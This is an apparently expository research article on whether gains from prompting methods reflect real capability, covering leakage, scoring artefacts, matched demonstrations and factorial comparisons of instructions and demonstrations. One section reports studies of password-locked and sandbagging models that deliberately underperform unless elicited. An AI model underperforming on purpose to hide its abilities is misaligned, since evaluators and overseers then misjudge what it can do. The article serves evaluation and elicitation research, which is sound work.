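# Do gains from a prompting method reflect real capability? Testing for leakage and evaluation artefacts with matched examples

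## Prompts, demonstrations and the argument from a higher score

A large language model is a program that takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the continuation. After training, a user can still change the output a great deal by changing the prompt. A prompting method is a procedure for writing or assembling prompts without changing the weights. Researchers mostly judge prompting methods on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. They run the same model with an old prompt and a new one, and if the new one scores higher, they often conclude that it draws more ability out of the model. That conclusion may be right, but a new prompt usually differs from the old one in more than one respect, and the score can rise for reasons that have little to do with the method.

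### What goes into a prompt

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, write a prompt as

P(x) = [I, e₁, …, eₖ, x]

where x is the question at hand, I is the instruction and e₁ to eₖ are k demonstrations. The brackets mean only that the pieces follow one another as a single text. The instruction describes the task or how to answer it. A demonstration is a worked input-output pair: another question of the same kind together with its answer, and sometimes the working that leads to the answer. Some papers say "exemplar" or "few-shot example" for the same thing.

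News sorting is a simple example. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models assign articles to World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. They listed the four categories in the instruction and told the models to reply with the category name alone. Each demonstration is an article followed by the word "Category:" and the right label, and x is a new article followed by "Category:" and a blank. They took the demonstrations and the test articles from separate pools, so no article could be used as both.

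With k = 0, the prompt shrinks to [I, x] and the setting is called zero-shot. One demonstration makes it one-shot, and several make it few-shot. These names come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Its few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as the model's input could hold. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly zero-shot, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several, all with the same weights.

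Brown and colleagues use the term "in-context learning" for picking up a task from the prompt in this way, though in a footnote they leave open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises a pattern from its training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, calls the word "learning" misleading because the prompt may only specify a task the model could already perform. Getting a model to show an ability it already has, as opposed to giving it new information, is usually called elicitation.

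Demonstrations can do either, which is why they complicate comparisons. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, distinguish four things that demonstrations provide: the pairing of each input with its correct label, a sample of the kind of text to expect, the range of possible labels, and the format of an answer. A zero-shot prompt may lack all four, so a few-shot prompt may score higher just because it shows the model what the labels look like.

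### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting, the best-known prompting method, began as a change to the demonstrations in few-shot prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a line of reasoning to each demonstration. For example, where the standard prompt answers a question about tennis balls with only the number 11, theirs also includes the working, that five balls plus two cans of three makes 11. The model then tends to write out its own steps before answering the new question.

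In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Using Wei and colleagues' eight demonstrations, the model scored 15.6% when the demonstrations gave only answers and 48.7% when they included reasoning. Kojima, Gu and colleagues then removed the demonstrations. They added "Let's think step by step" to the question, let the model write, and fed its reasoning back with a short phrase asking for the final number. The zero-shot score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Demonstrations could not have caused that rise, because neither zero-shot prompt had any.

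The contrast between prompts with and without reasoning has since blurred. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that three leading developers now sell flagship models that reason unless told not to and have no setting to turn the reasoning off.

### Letting a program write the prompt

In automatic prompt optimisation a program, usually a second language model, rewrites a prompt to raise its score on labelled examples. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a plain version of the procedure, which needs three separate sets of labelled items:

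1. Run the current prompt on the training set and collect the questions it gets wrong.
2. Show those failures, with the prompt, to the second model and ask it for revised prompts.
3. Score the revisions on the validation set and keep the best. Repeat, here for at most three rounds.
4. Run the chosen prompt on the test set, which has played no part so far.

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a widely used optimiser, extends this loop. The second model receives the full record of a few attempts, along with written feedback such as error messages, and proposes a rewrite of the prompt. The rewrite joins the pool of candidates only if it scores higher than the prompt it was based on, using those same few tasks. The optimiser bases further rewrites on candidates that do best on at least one validation item, and it returns the candidate with the highest validation average. In one of the paper's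 examples, a single line asking for a search query became a page of advice on how to write one, including a sample query about the population of Madeira.

That sample query points to a weakness in the notation, since the text an optimiser labels I may contain material that belongs among the e's. Comparing two instructions therefore requires reading them first. Wan and colleagues found optimised "instructions" that contained worked examples from the validation set. On a task about the order of adjectives, one of these gave 84.5% accuracy with its full text and 71.0% with the examples removed.

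Prompts need a separate test set because the optimiser picks the candidate with the highest validation score. That prompt scored highest partly because it happened to suit those items, so its validation score overstates how good it is. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, ran an optimiser on five benchmarks and got back an edited prompt in 17 runs. Scores rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation items and 5.2 on the test items. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, worry instead that an optimiser with access to the training questions can write their answers into the prompt. They therefore split their data by topic. The optimiser worked with 24 training and 24 validation tasks, and the 500 test tasks shared no topic with either.

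### The gain, and what it hides

A gain is the score under the new prompt minus the score under the baseline prompt, on the same test items. Let cᵢ(P) be 1 if the model answers item i correctly under prompt P and 0 if it does not. Over n test items,

gain = (1/n) · Σᵢ [cᵢ(P_new) − cᵢ(P_base)]

Items with the same result under both prompts contribute nothing to the sum. What remains is the number of items that went from wrong to right, which Mitra and Mahmud call recovered, minus the number that went from right to wrong, which they call regressed:

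gain = (recovered − regressed) / n

In one of their runs, on 49 questions about whether a statement counts as hearsay in court, the optimised prompt corrected 7 wrong answers but got 6 wrong that had been right. The net gain was one question, or 2 percentage points, although 13 results had changed. The same pattern occurs with graded scores. Lumer and colleagues report an average rise of 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 287 tasks improving, 147 getting worse and 66 staying the same.

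The formula also gives the baseline as much weight as the new prompt. A gain can be large because the new prompt is good or because the baseline was bad, and readers cannot tell which from the gain alone.

### Two meanings of "matched examples"

Researchers who want a fair comparison often say that they matched the examples. The phrase covers two different precautions.

Demonstrations are matched when every condition being compared uses the same e₁ to eₖ in the same order. For example, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, drew ten fixed sets in advance for each task, setting and number of demonstrations, then used those sets for every test question and every model.

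Matched test items are the same questions asked under every condition, so that researchers can compare results question by question. Ariel and colleagues use them by having each model answer every question with chain-of-thought and under two baselines.

A study can match the test items without matching the demonstrations, or the reverse. Running a zero-shot and an eight-shot prompt on the same 200 questions matches only the test items. If a study instead reuses eight demonstrations from an older paper and compares its own score on 200 questions with that paper's score on 1,000, the demonstrations are matched but the test items are not. Using the same test items ensures that neither prompt was tested on easier questions, but one prompt may still have had more helpful demonstrations.

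Chain-of-thought prompting in its original form is hard to classify as using matched or unmatched demonstrations. Wei and colleagues kept the questions and final answers in their demonstrations and added reasoning between them. The demonstrations can be considered matched because the added reasoning is the method itself, but it is also new content that the standard prompt lacks. Kojima and colleagues' version avoids this problem by using no demonstrations, and designs that cross several instructions with several sets of demonstrations address it more generally.

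### The argument

The inference from a higher score can now take a definite form. The score rose under the new prompt; therefore the method brings out more ability in the model. What "more ability" amounts to is itself in dispute, but on any account the step needs five premises:

1. The demonstrations do not explain the rise.
2. No answers leaked. Leakage is any route by which information about the test answers reaches the prompt, its designer or the model.
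3. Both prompts had the same scoring and the same resources. Otherwise the rise may be an evaluation artefact, a difference in score without any difference in the quality of the answers.
4. The rise is not the product of chance or selection.
5. The rise holds beyond the models and test items that first showed it.

An invented case shows how each of the five premises can fail. A city library wants a model to route readers' letters to one of four departments. The old prompt names the departments and asks the model to choose one. The new prompt asks the model to list the facts in the letter first, and includes eight demonstrations. On 200 test letters, the old prompt gets 140 right and the new one 152, a gain of 6 percentage points. The library's staff attribute the gain to listing the facts. In each version below, exactly one premise fails.

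Suppose the library sends complaints about late fees to Accounts, a house rule that no outsider could guess, and two of the eight demonstrations happen to show it. When someone adds the same eight demonstrations to the old prompt, it also scores 152, so listing the facts did not contribute to the higher score.

Or suppose the designer read the misrouted test letters after a first trial and added a few hints that happened to fit them. The twelve extra letters would then be the ones the hints were for. This kind of leakage can raise a score by far more than 6 points. In a side experiment on the hearsay questions, Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser reached 73.4% on the test items when it could not use them and 95.3% when it received them as feedback.

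In the version where the third premise fails, the scoring program accepts only a bare department name. Under the old prompt, the model named the right department in a full sentence for twelve letters, and the program marked all twelve answers wrong. Baselines can also mislead in less obvious ways. Ariel and colleagues measured how much chain-of-thought improved one commercial model's score on competition mathematics. It added 2.7 points when the baseline prompt only asked for the final answer, because the model usually wrote out some working anyway, and 16.0 points when they cut the baseline answer short after a few words.

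If the staff tried forty wordings of the new prompt on these 200 letters and reported only the best, its higher score could be due to chance and selection. Any rewording will correct the results for some borderline letters and introduce errors in others. Among forty wordings, one could easily come out a dozen letters ahead without being any better, and its lead would disappear on the next 200 letters.

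Finally, suppose the gain is real, but the library then moves to a newer model that lists the facts without being asked. The new prompt now adds nothing. Real data can show an outright reversal. When Dwivedi and Soni went from no demonstrations to two, the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from 0.53 to 0.87 out of 1, while that of the larger Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.91 to 0.64. Their study is small and covers one easy task, but it is enough to show that a gain on one model can't be taken as a gain on models in general.

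These failures have different consequences for the library. If the demonstrations produced the gain, the library still routes letters better than before and has only credited the wrong cause. If the gain came from leakage or selection, the library has no reason to expect better routing of future letters. A failure of the fifth premise narrows the claim without overturning it. None of the five versions shows that listing the facts is useless in general, only that this score is no evidence that it helps.

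Which error matters most depends on who needs the answer. Researchers who compare methods need to know what caused the gain, because if they credit the wrong component, others will build on it. Evaluators, who estimate what a model can do, can overestimate its ability because of a leaked or lucky gain, or underestimate it because of a poor prompt. Wan and colleagues warn that zero-shot scores may neither reflect nor predict a model's full potential. Evaluators may accept a gain that comes entirely from the demonstrations if the model's users could supply the same demonstrations.

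## What counts as a real gain in capability

Researchers use two accounts of ability, which can lead to different conclusions from the same scores. Both distinguish what a model does from what it could do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes this distinction informally. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs that represent the task. It possesses the capability if it would exhibit that capability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability. For translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

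Testing this requires a fixed task, a fixed scoring rule and a set R of reasonable prompts. Let S(P) be the share of the task's questions that the model answers correctly under prompt P. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, proposed two ways to summarise the scores:

best(R) = max S(P), over all prompts P in R

average(R) = (1/|R|) · Σ S(P), over the same prompts

One can judge a prompting method by comparing the reasonable prompts that use it with those that do not. If capability is measured by the best prompt, the method brings out more ability when its best prompt beats the best prompt without it. If capability is measured across all reasonable prompts, the method's prompts must score higher on average. The usual experiment compares one new prompt with one old prompt, which gives a poor estimate of either difference.

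### The best score a fair prompt can reach

The argument for using the best score across prompts is that a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that succeeds with one fair prompt has the ability, even if it fails with ten others, which may only be bad prompts. This matters most to evaluators who check a model for dangerous abilities, because someone else may find a working prompt that they missed. The best score also suits a company that will build one fixed prompt into a product.

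In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue from a company's perspective that benchmarks usually give every model the same prompt, whereas companies tune the prompt to the model they use. They tested five models released in 2024, left unnamed for confidentiality, on three public benchmarks and five internal industry datasets. An optimiser rewrote the instruction separately for each model. On the public benchmarks, a second optimiser also chose demonstrations.

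Optimising the prompts changed the ranking of the models a great deal. Sadjoli and colleagues measured the change with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Between the original and optimised prompts, tau averaged 0.23 for instructions alone and 0.36 with demonstrations. One dataset reused its tuning items as test items, but leaving it out raises the first average only to 0.27. On GSM8K, Model B led with 85.0% under the shared prompt, compared with 81.3% for Model D. After optimisation, Model D scored 93.0% and Model B 89.7%.

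Some of this reshuffling may be noise, because the five models started within 13 questions of one another on a 300-question GSM8K test and the researchers ran each optimisation only once. The large individual changes are stronger evidence. In extracting data from delivery notes, Model B rose from 24.6% to 73.1% and passed two models that had been far ahead of it, so anyone choosing a model by the shared prompt would have badly underrated Model B.

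A search over prompts gives only a lower bound on the best score, because nobody can try every reasonable prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the best-scoring prompt on new items, because its score is partly luck.

### The score that holds across many prompts

Most people who use a model do not know its best prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using about 5,000 paraphrased instructions in total. On a rhyming task, two models shared first place with a best score of 0.74 out of 1, but their averages over all the paraphrases were 0.17 and 0.15. Judged by their best score, these models can find rhymes, but most people who asked them to would get poor results. Small edits also had opposite effects on related models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the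 average score of Flan-T5-large by 0.28 and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 0.46. If a prompting method's gain depends this closely on one word, little of the gain should be credited to the method.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, replied that much of this sensitivity comes from scoring. They ran seven newer models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional scorer compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. Hua and colleagues instead let the model answer freely and had a second model judge whether it was right. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across the templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Mizrahi and colleagues scored many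 of their tasks by exact string matching, so some of the spread they found may also come from scoring.

But better scoring did not remove all the instability. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science benchmark, the same correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators also checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks. Their verdict was the same across all 12 templates for 73% of questions overall and 52% on GPQA Diamond. The average score can therefore stay steady while many individual answers change with the wording.

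The average score also depends on which prompts are included, so adding clumsy paraphrases would lower it without any change in the model. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on the purpose of the evaluation, and this seems right for prompting methods too. Testing whether a model could ever do a task requires the best score, but recommending a method for general use is a claim about the average.

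### Ability, information and answer form

Both accounts depend on which prompts count as reasonable, and that depends on what a prompt adds. A prompt can bring out an ability the model already has, supply task information the model lacked, or set the form of the answer. One prompt may do all three, but two checks help to separate them. The first is to rescore the answers from both the baseline prompt and the new prompt on content alone. Any part of the gain that disappears came from form. The second is to add the new prompt's task information to the baseline prompt. Any further part of the gain that disappears came from that information, and the rest may reflect an ability the model already had.

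A gain is easiest to judge when the prompt only tells the model where to write its answer. Sadjoli and colleagues' scorer for GSM8K took the last number in a response as the answer. On a question about planting and felling trees, Model D correctly worked out that 91 were left, but its final sentence included the phrase "after 10 years", so the scorer read the answer as 10. The optimised prompt told the model to highlight its final answer at the end, and the same result then counted as correct. Sadjoli and colleagues do not report how much of Model D's 11.7-point rise came from this change.

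At the other extreme, a prompt that contains an answer key supplies what the test was meant to measure. The French dictionary does this too, but it would also help with words that aren't on the test, and an answer key would not. Such material can end up in a prompt by accident, as happened with the validation examples inside optimised instructions.

Defining an ambiguous task also supplies information, but its purpose is to clarify what the task is. In one of the industry datasets, models sort employees' queries into transactions, information requests and analytics. Model A labelled "How can I create credit and debit memo requests?" a transaction. This was reasonable because the prompt listed "create" among the typical transactional actions, but the expected label was information request. The optimised prompt clarified the company's categories by adding that information requests often start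 with "how", and the model then chose the expected label. Without that definition, the baseline score partly reflects guesswork, so a fair comparison includes the definition in both prompts.

A prompt that states a needed formula is harder to classify, because the answer depends on the model. If the model can write down the formula when asked, the prompt is a reminder and any gain counts as elicitation; otherwise, the prompt has supplied information. The baseline score can't distinguish these two cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task. A model with a latent ability and a model without it can get the same zero-shot score. The paper proposes measuring how many bits of useful information the training examples add to the weights, and it treats learning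 the answer format as separate from gaining the capability. Its mathematics does not cover prompts, but a similar intuition applies. A large gain from one short, general sentence is better evidence of existing ability than the same gain from three pages of task-specific advice.

### Demonstrations that hide an ability

Adding correct information can also make a model worse. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, built 60 tasks from textbook formulas in five sciences. In one task, the model receives temperature readings from a cooling object. It must infer the cooling rate and the surrounding temperature, then predict when the object will reach 30 °C. GPT-5.2 attempted 50 problems per task with no demonstrations and 50 with ten demonstrations. The demonstrations followed the same formula as the test problem but gave only inputs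 and correct answers.

Jang and colleagues then added two controls using demonstrations with full derivations, one with demonstrations from other tasks in the same science and one with demonstrations from the task being tested. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Science | No demonstrations | Ten, answers only | Ten, derivations from other tasks | Ten, derivations from the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
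| Economics | 88.3 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 99.7 |
| Chemistry | 66.0 | 59.8 | 62.2 | 98.9 |
| Physics | 85.0 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 99.4 |
| Biology | 71.2 | 72.5 | 69.2 | 99.2 |
| Geoscience | 55.3 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 98.6 |

The near-perfect scores in the last column measure copying. The model could follow the procedure it was shown and change the numbers, so these scores are little evidence of what it knew. When the derivations came from other tasks, the model couldn't copy the answer, and the economics score recovered less than a third of what it had lost.

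One economics problem shows how the loss happened. Without demonstrations, the model correctly derived a consumer benefit of 1481.5 in a market with two competing firms. With demonstrations, it derived the quantity sold correctly, but then estimated the benefit by drawing a line between two of the examples and got 1544.8. A second model sorted the written reasoning by strategy, and its labels matched those of human annotators in 96 of 100 cases. With demonstrations, the share of answers derived purely from a known law fell by 6 to 20 points in all five sciences. Three other models also did worse in economics with demonstrations, by 6.4 to 10.3 points.

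The change of strategy explains only part of the loss. With demonstrations, GPT-5.2 gave about 94 fewer correct answers out of 600 in economics. Based on the accuracy that Jang and colleagues report for each strategy, roughly half of that loss came from answers that still counted as derivations, whose accuracy fell from 88.3% to 78.2%. The demonstrations seem to have disrupted the calculation even when the model still used the formula.

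Performance in geoscience improved largely because the demonstrations cleared up ambiguities, so Jang and colleagues attribute the gain to conventions the demonstrations supplied rather than to improved knowledge. In a task about sediment settling in water, the model had the law right but subtracted a change in depth that should have been added. The demonstrations showed the intended direction, and accuracy on that task rose from 26% to 100%.

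Naming the formula alongside the demonstrations did not reliably help. It raised the geoscience score further, to 77.9%, but lowered the economics score to 67.9%. The model had already used a known law in every economics trial without demonstrations, so reminding it of the formula could add little.

These results make any gain over a few-shot baseline harder to interpret. In economics, a new method could gain 15 points over the ten-demonstration prompt just by undoing the harm the demonstrations did. On the best-score account, that gain would not reveal any new capability, because a prompt with no demonstrations already reached 88.3%.

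### Models with a known hidden ability

With an ordinary model, nobody knows the true ability that a prompt is supposed to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model when it does not. Because the ability was deliberately built in, researchers can tell when an elicitation method fails to find it.

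Their main experiments tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning without the password. A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it on tasks with long written answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. They made no special effort to stop clever prompts from getting past the lock, so they consider the models poorly suited to testing prompts.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on models they had instructed to underperform. Adding five demonstrations raised Qwen3-32B's score on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU from 27.3% to 73.0%. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score only from 16.5% to 20.0%, and lowered Mistral-24B's from 24.3% to 15.6%. An evaluator who relied on five-shot prompts would have found the hidden knowledge in Qwen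 but missed it in the other two models.

The results also depended on how the ability was hidden. For a password-locked version of Mistral, five demonstrations gave 57.8%, and writing the first words of the answer for the model gave 57.0%. For a version whose ability the developers had suppressed by a different training method, the same two techniques gave 26.8% and 60.8%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of deliberate underperformance, cautions that training may unlock password-locked models more easily than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. A technique that fails on a test model has certainly missed an ability, but one that succeeds could still miss an ability hidden in another way.

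## Comparing prompts while holding the demonstrations fixed

A prompting method that comes with its own demonstrations has to beat a baseline that uses the same demonstrations. Otherwise, its gains may come from the demonstrations rather than the instruction. This control takes one extra run, which pairs the old instruction with the new demonstrations. A fuller version runs all four combinations of old and new instructions and demonstrations, and also measures how much the effects of the two changes overlap.

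### The two-by-two design

Call the old instruction I₀, the new one I₁ and the set of demonstrations E. They combine into four prompts, and the same model answers the same test questions under each. Let S be the share of correct answers, with the first subscript for the instruction and the second for the demonstrations:

| | No demonstrations | Demonstrations E |
|---|---|---|
| Old instruction | S₀₀ | S₀₁ |
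| New instruction | S₁₀ | S₁₁ |

Each column gives one estimate of what the new instruction is worth:

instruction effect without demonstrations = S₁₀ − S₀₀

instruction effect with demonstrations = S₁₁ − S₀₁

Each row does the same for the demonstrations:

demonstration effect under the old instruction = S₀₁ − S₀₀

demonstration effect under the new instruction = S₁₁ − S₁₀

The interaction is the difference between the two instruction effects:

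interaction = (S₁₁ − S₀₁) − (S₁₀ − S₀₀)

A positive interaction means that the instruction is worth more when the demonstrations are there. A negative one means that the two overlap, so that each supplies part of what the other would have supplied. A study that compares only the old prompt without demonstrations and the new prompt with them measures everything at once:

S₁₁ − S₀₀ = (S₁₀ − S₀₀) + (S₀₁ − S₀₀) + interaction

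In the library example, the old prompt routed 70% of letters correctly without demonstrations, and the old and new prompts each routed 76% correctly with them. The instruction effect with demonstrations is therefore zero. But the staff never ran the new instruction without demonstrations. If it scored 70%, listing the facts would not help on these letters. If it scored 76%, the interaction would be −6 points, and listing the facts would work as well as the demonstrations but add nothing to them.

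Which instruction effect to report depends on the claim. S₁₁ − S₀₁ is the right figure for a method that always includes demonstrations, and S₁₀ − S₀₀ is the right figure for users who have no labelled examples. Identifying which property of the demonstrations helped requires further controls, such as giving them wrong labels.

### What else has to stay the same

The right-hand column is a fair comparison only if the demonstrations in its two cells are matched, including their order.

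The number and choice of demonstrations also affect accuracy. Wan and colleagues gave Google's PaLM 2 randomly chosen demonstrations on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks selected because language models performed poorly on them. Average accuracy was 60.3% with no demonstrations, 62.4% with one, and 66.9% with either three or twenty. With three demonstrations chosen by a search, it was 72.9%. A baseline with three random demonstrations is therefore not a fair comparison for a method with three selected ones.

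Any working shown in the demonstrations must match too, because it can act as an instruction. One of the tasks gives a chain of statements such as "Ryan says Audrie lies" and asks whether the last speaker tells the truth. PaLM 2 got about 55% right with a general prompt and 82% with the best optimised instruction, which described the steps in words. With demonstrations that worked through each link in a fixed pattern, it got 97%. If the baseline had received the same questions and answers without that working, researchers would have attributed the pattern's effect to the instruction. When the working is the method being tested, as in the original chain-of-thought prompts, researchers need two baselines. One uses demonstrations with answers only, to test the working, and the other uses the full demonstrations, to test any further change to the instruction.

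The layout can differ unintentionally. Wan and colleagues followed the original papers' templates, so their starting instruction came after the question, at the beginning of the model's answer, and was repeated in every demonstration. For two of the optimisers, the instruction came before the question and appeared only once. Some of the apparent effect of better wording could come from the new position.

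Finally, both sides of the comparison should have had access to the same labelled data. An optimiser needs labelled questions to score candidate instructions, even if none of those questions ends up in the prompt. Wan and colleagues argue that such a method is not really zero-shot. The scoring also yields correct answers from the model, which can serve as demonstrations without any more labelled data. An instruction tuned on 50 labelled questions should therefore be compared with a baseline that could use those 50 questions too.

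### The four cells on PaLM 2

Wan and colleagues' main experiment covers the whole design. The models in this 2024 experiment are long out of date, but its method of comparison is still current. For each of 26 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, they set aside 20% of the questions for tuning and tested on the rest. The old instruction was "Let's think step by step". The new one came from ProTeGi, an optimiser in which a second model critiques the first model's mistakes and then rewrites the instruction. To choose demonstrations, they started with random sets of three, kept the set with the highest validation score and repeatedly tried swapping one demonstration for another.

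PaLM 2 averaged 60.30% with neither change, 68.13% with the optimised instruction alone, 72.92% with the optimised demonstrations alone and 77.29% with both. The optimised instruction added 7.83 points without the optimised demonstrations and 4.37 with them, so reporting only the first figure would overstate the instruction's benefit to anyone who uses demonstrations. The optimised demonstrations added 12.62 points with the old instruction and 9.16 with the optimised one.

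The two separate gains add up to 20.45 points, but the combined gain is 16.99, so the interaction is −3.46 points. Using both is better than using either alone, but the combination is not arithmetically greater than the sum of its parts, although Wan and colleagues describe it that way.

ProTeGi was the best of the four instruction optimisers tested on this model. Two of the others added 5.36 and 2.74 points without demonstrations, but changed the score by only −0.15 and 0.14 points with optimised ones. Their gains on the test questions were real, but anyone who already had good demonstrations would have gained almost nothing from them. Even three random demonstrations removed much of the effect of ProTeGi's instruction, reducing its gain to 3.90 points.

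The same subtraction is possible for other models and for MMLU. The last two rows use the best of 32 random sets of demonstrations.

| Model and benchmark | Instruction effect without demonstrations | Instruction effect with optimised demonstrations | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, BIG-Bench Hard | 7.83 | 4.37 | −3.46 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, BIG-Bench Hard | 2.77 | 3.24 | +0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, BIG-Bench Hard | 5.32 | 2.07 | −3.25 |
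| GPT-3.5, 11 BIG-Bench Hard tasks | 9.91 | 3.38 | −6.53 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 3.96 | −0.44 | −4.40 |

Demonstrations reduced the instruction's apparent benefit by more than 40% in four of the five rows, and eliminated it on MMLU. The exception is Gemini 1.0 Pro. Overlap is therefore common but can't be assumed, so a researcher has to run the fourth cell to measure the effect.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. On the adjective-order task, ProTeGi's instruction raised the score by 29.0 points without demonstrations but lowered it by 4.5 points with them. On a multi-step arithmetic task, it raised the score by only 5.0 points without demonstrations but by 31.0 points with them, from 51.5% to 82.5%.

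### Why the match is imperfect

The arithmetic result is weaker evidence for the instruction than it looks, because the demonstrations in the two cells were different. Wan and colleagues built them from the model's own correct answers, generated under whichever instruction they were testing. Changing the instruction therefore also changed the working inside the demonstrations.

They print an example from the arithmetic task, using a different optimiser. The model answered with bare lines of calculation under the old instruction, and with labelled steps, each explained in a sentence, under the optimised one. The demonstrations were made from these answers, so they had the same layouts. When the optimised prompt scores higher, the cause may be the instruction itself or the better working in the demonstrations. The distinction is unimportant to someone who only wants the best prompt, but it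 matters for crediting the instruction, because the 4.37 points mix its direct effect with its effect on the demonstrations.

The remedy is to generate the demonstrations once and use the same set with both instructions. Wan and colleagues came close to this in a side experiment on 11 tasks, where they chose demonstrations under the starting instruction, froze them and then optimised the instruction. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 79.69%, against 78.18% when the whole search budget was used to choose demonstrations. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 86.97%, against 85.75%. These gains of 1.51 and 1.22 points are small, equal to roughly 30 and 25 more correct answers out of about 2,000. They may also understate the instruction's value, since the frozen demonstrations came from a shorter search than the ones they were compared with.

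The search budget was also unequal in the main experiment, but there it favoured optimising both components, which took 64 passes through the validation questions, compared with 32 for optimising one. When Wan and colleagues limited PaLM 2 to 32 passes in total, with 8 for the instruction and 24 for the demonstrations, it still reached 76.41%. Most of the advantage over optimising demonstrations alone therefore remained when the budgets were equal.

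### Examples hidden in the instruction

The design assumes that I₀ and I₁ contain no demonstrations, but ProTeGi's instruction for the adjective task included worked examples. When Wan and colleagues removed them, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 71.0%. With only the examples, it was 80.5%. Removing all the rules about adjective order therefore lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, while removing the examples lowered it by 13.5. (The paper's figure prints 4.5 instead of 4.0, which does not match its own percentages.)

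The old instruction scored 55.5% on this task without demonstrations. Treating it as the prompt with neither rules nor examples gives a rough two-by-two design for separating the effects of these two parts of the new "instruction". The rules added 15.5 points without the examples and 4.0 with them. A zero-shot comparison would have made the full 29.0-point rise look like the effect of a better instruction, although a prompt with the examples and no rules accounts for 25.0 of those points.

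ProTeGi's second model was meant to turn a list of mistakes into general advice, but it seems to have copied the mistakes into the prompt instead, each with its wrong prediction and correct label. These examples turned a supposedly zero-shot prompt into a few-shot one, though they contained no test answers.

Wan and colleagues report that such examples are surprisingly common in high-scoring instructions. A program that looks for copied validation text would miss some of them. In one search, the winning "instruction" for the arithmetic task was a solved algebra equation with a hint, although the task contains no equations. The rewriting model had evidently made it up. Any worked examples that a reader finds in an instruction belong in E, and the old instruction should get them too.

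### GEPA's case for instructions alone

Demonstrations may have helped so much in these results because older models were weak at following instructions. Agrawal and colleagues interpret the success of GEPA this way. GEPA writes instructions and adds no separate demonstrations. They tested it on six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, and one of the main methods they compared it with was MIPROv2, an optimiser that searches over instructions and demonstrations together.

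GEPA tests each rewritten prompt on three training tasks before adding it to the pool of candidates. To keep the search from getting stuck, it chooses the next candidate to revise from those that score highest on at least one validation item. It discards any of these that another dominates across the whole set, then picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of items on which it scores highest. In a test with the small model Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always revising the best candidate.

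GEPA has an optional step called Merge for systems that use several prompts in sequence. Merge combines prompts from two candidates that have improved different parts of the system. GEPA gained 12.19 points on average without Merge and 13.33 with it, while MIPROv2 gained 5.64. The 13.33 figure is from the better of two GEPA variants, and Merge lowered the gain on Qwen3 8B from 9.62 to 7.17.

The results by benchmark, without Merge, are more informative than the averages. Agrawal and colleagues also ran MIPROv2 without demonstrations.

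| Benchmark | Unoptimised | MIPROv2, instruction only | MIPROv2, instruction and demonstrations | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several articles) | 38.00 | 38.00 | 58.00 | 69.00 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 47.79 | 52.04 | 49.15 | 52.72 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 46.33 | 51.33 | 48.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 78.57 | 91.85 | 83.37 | 94.47 |
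| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.33 | 48.67 | 51.33 | 59.33 |
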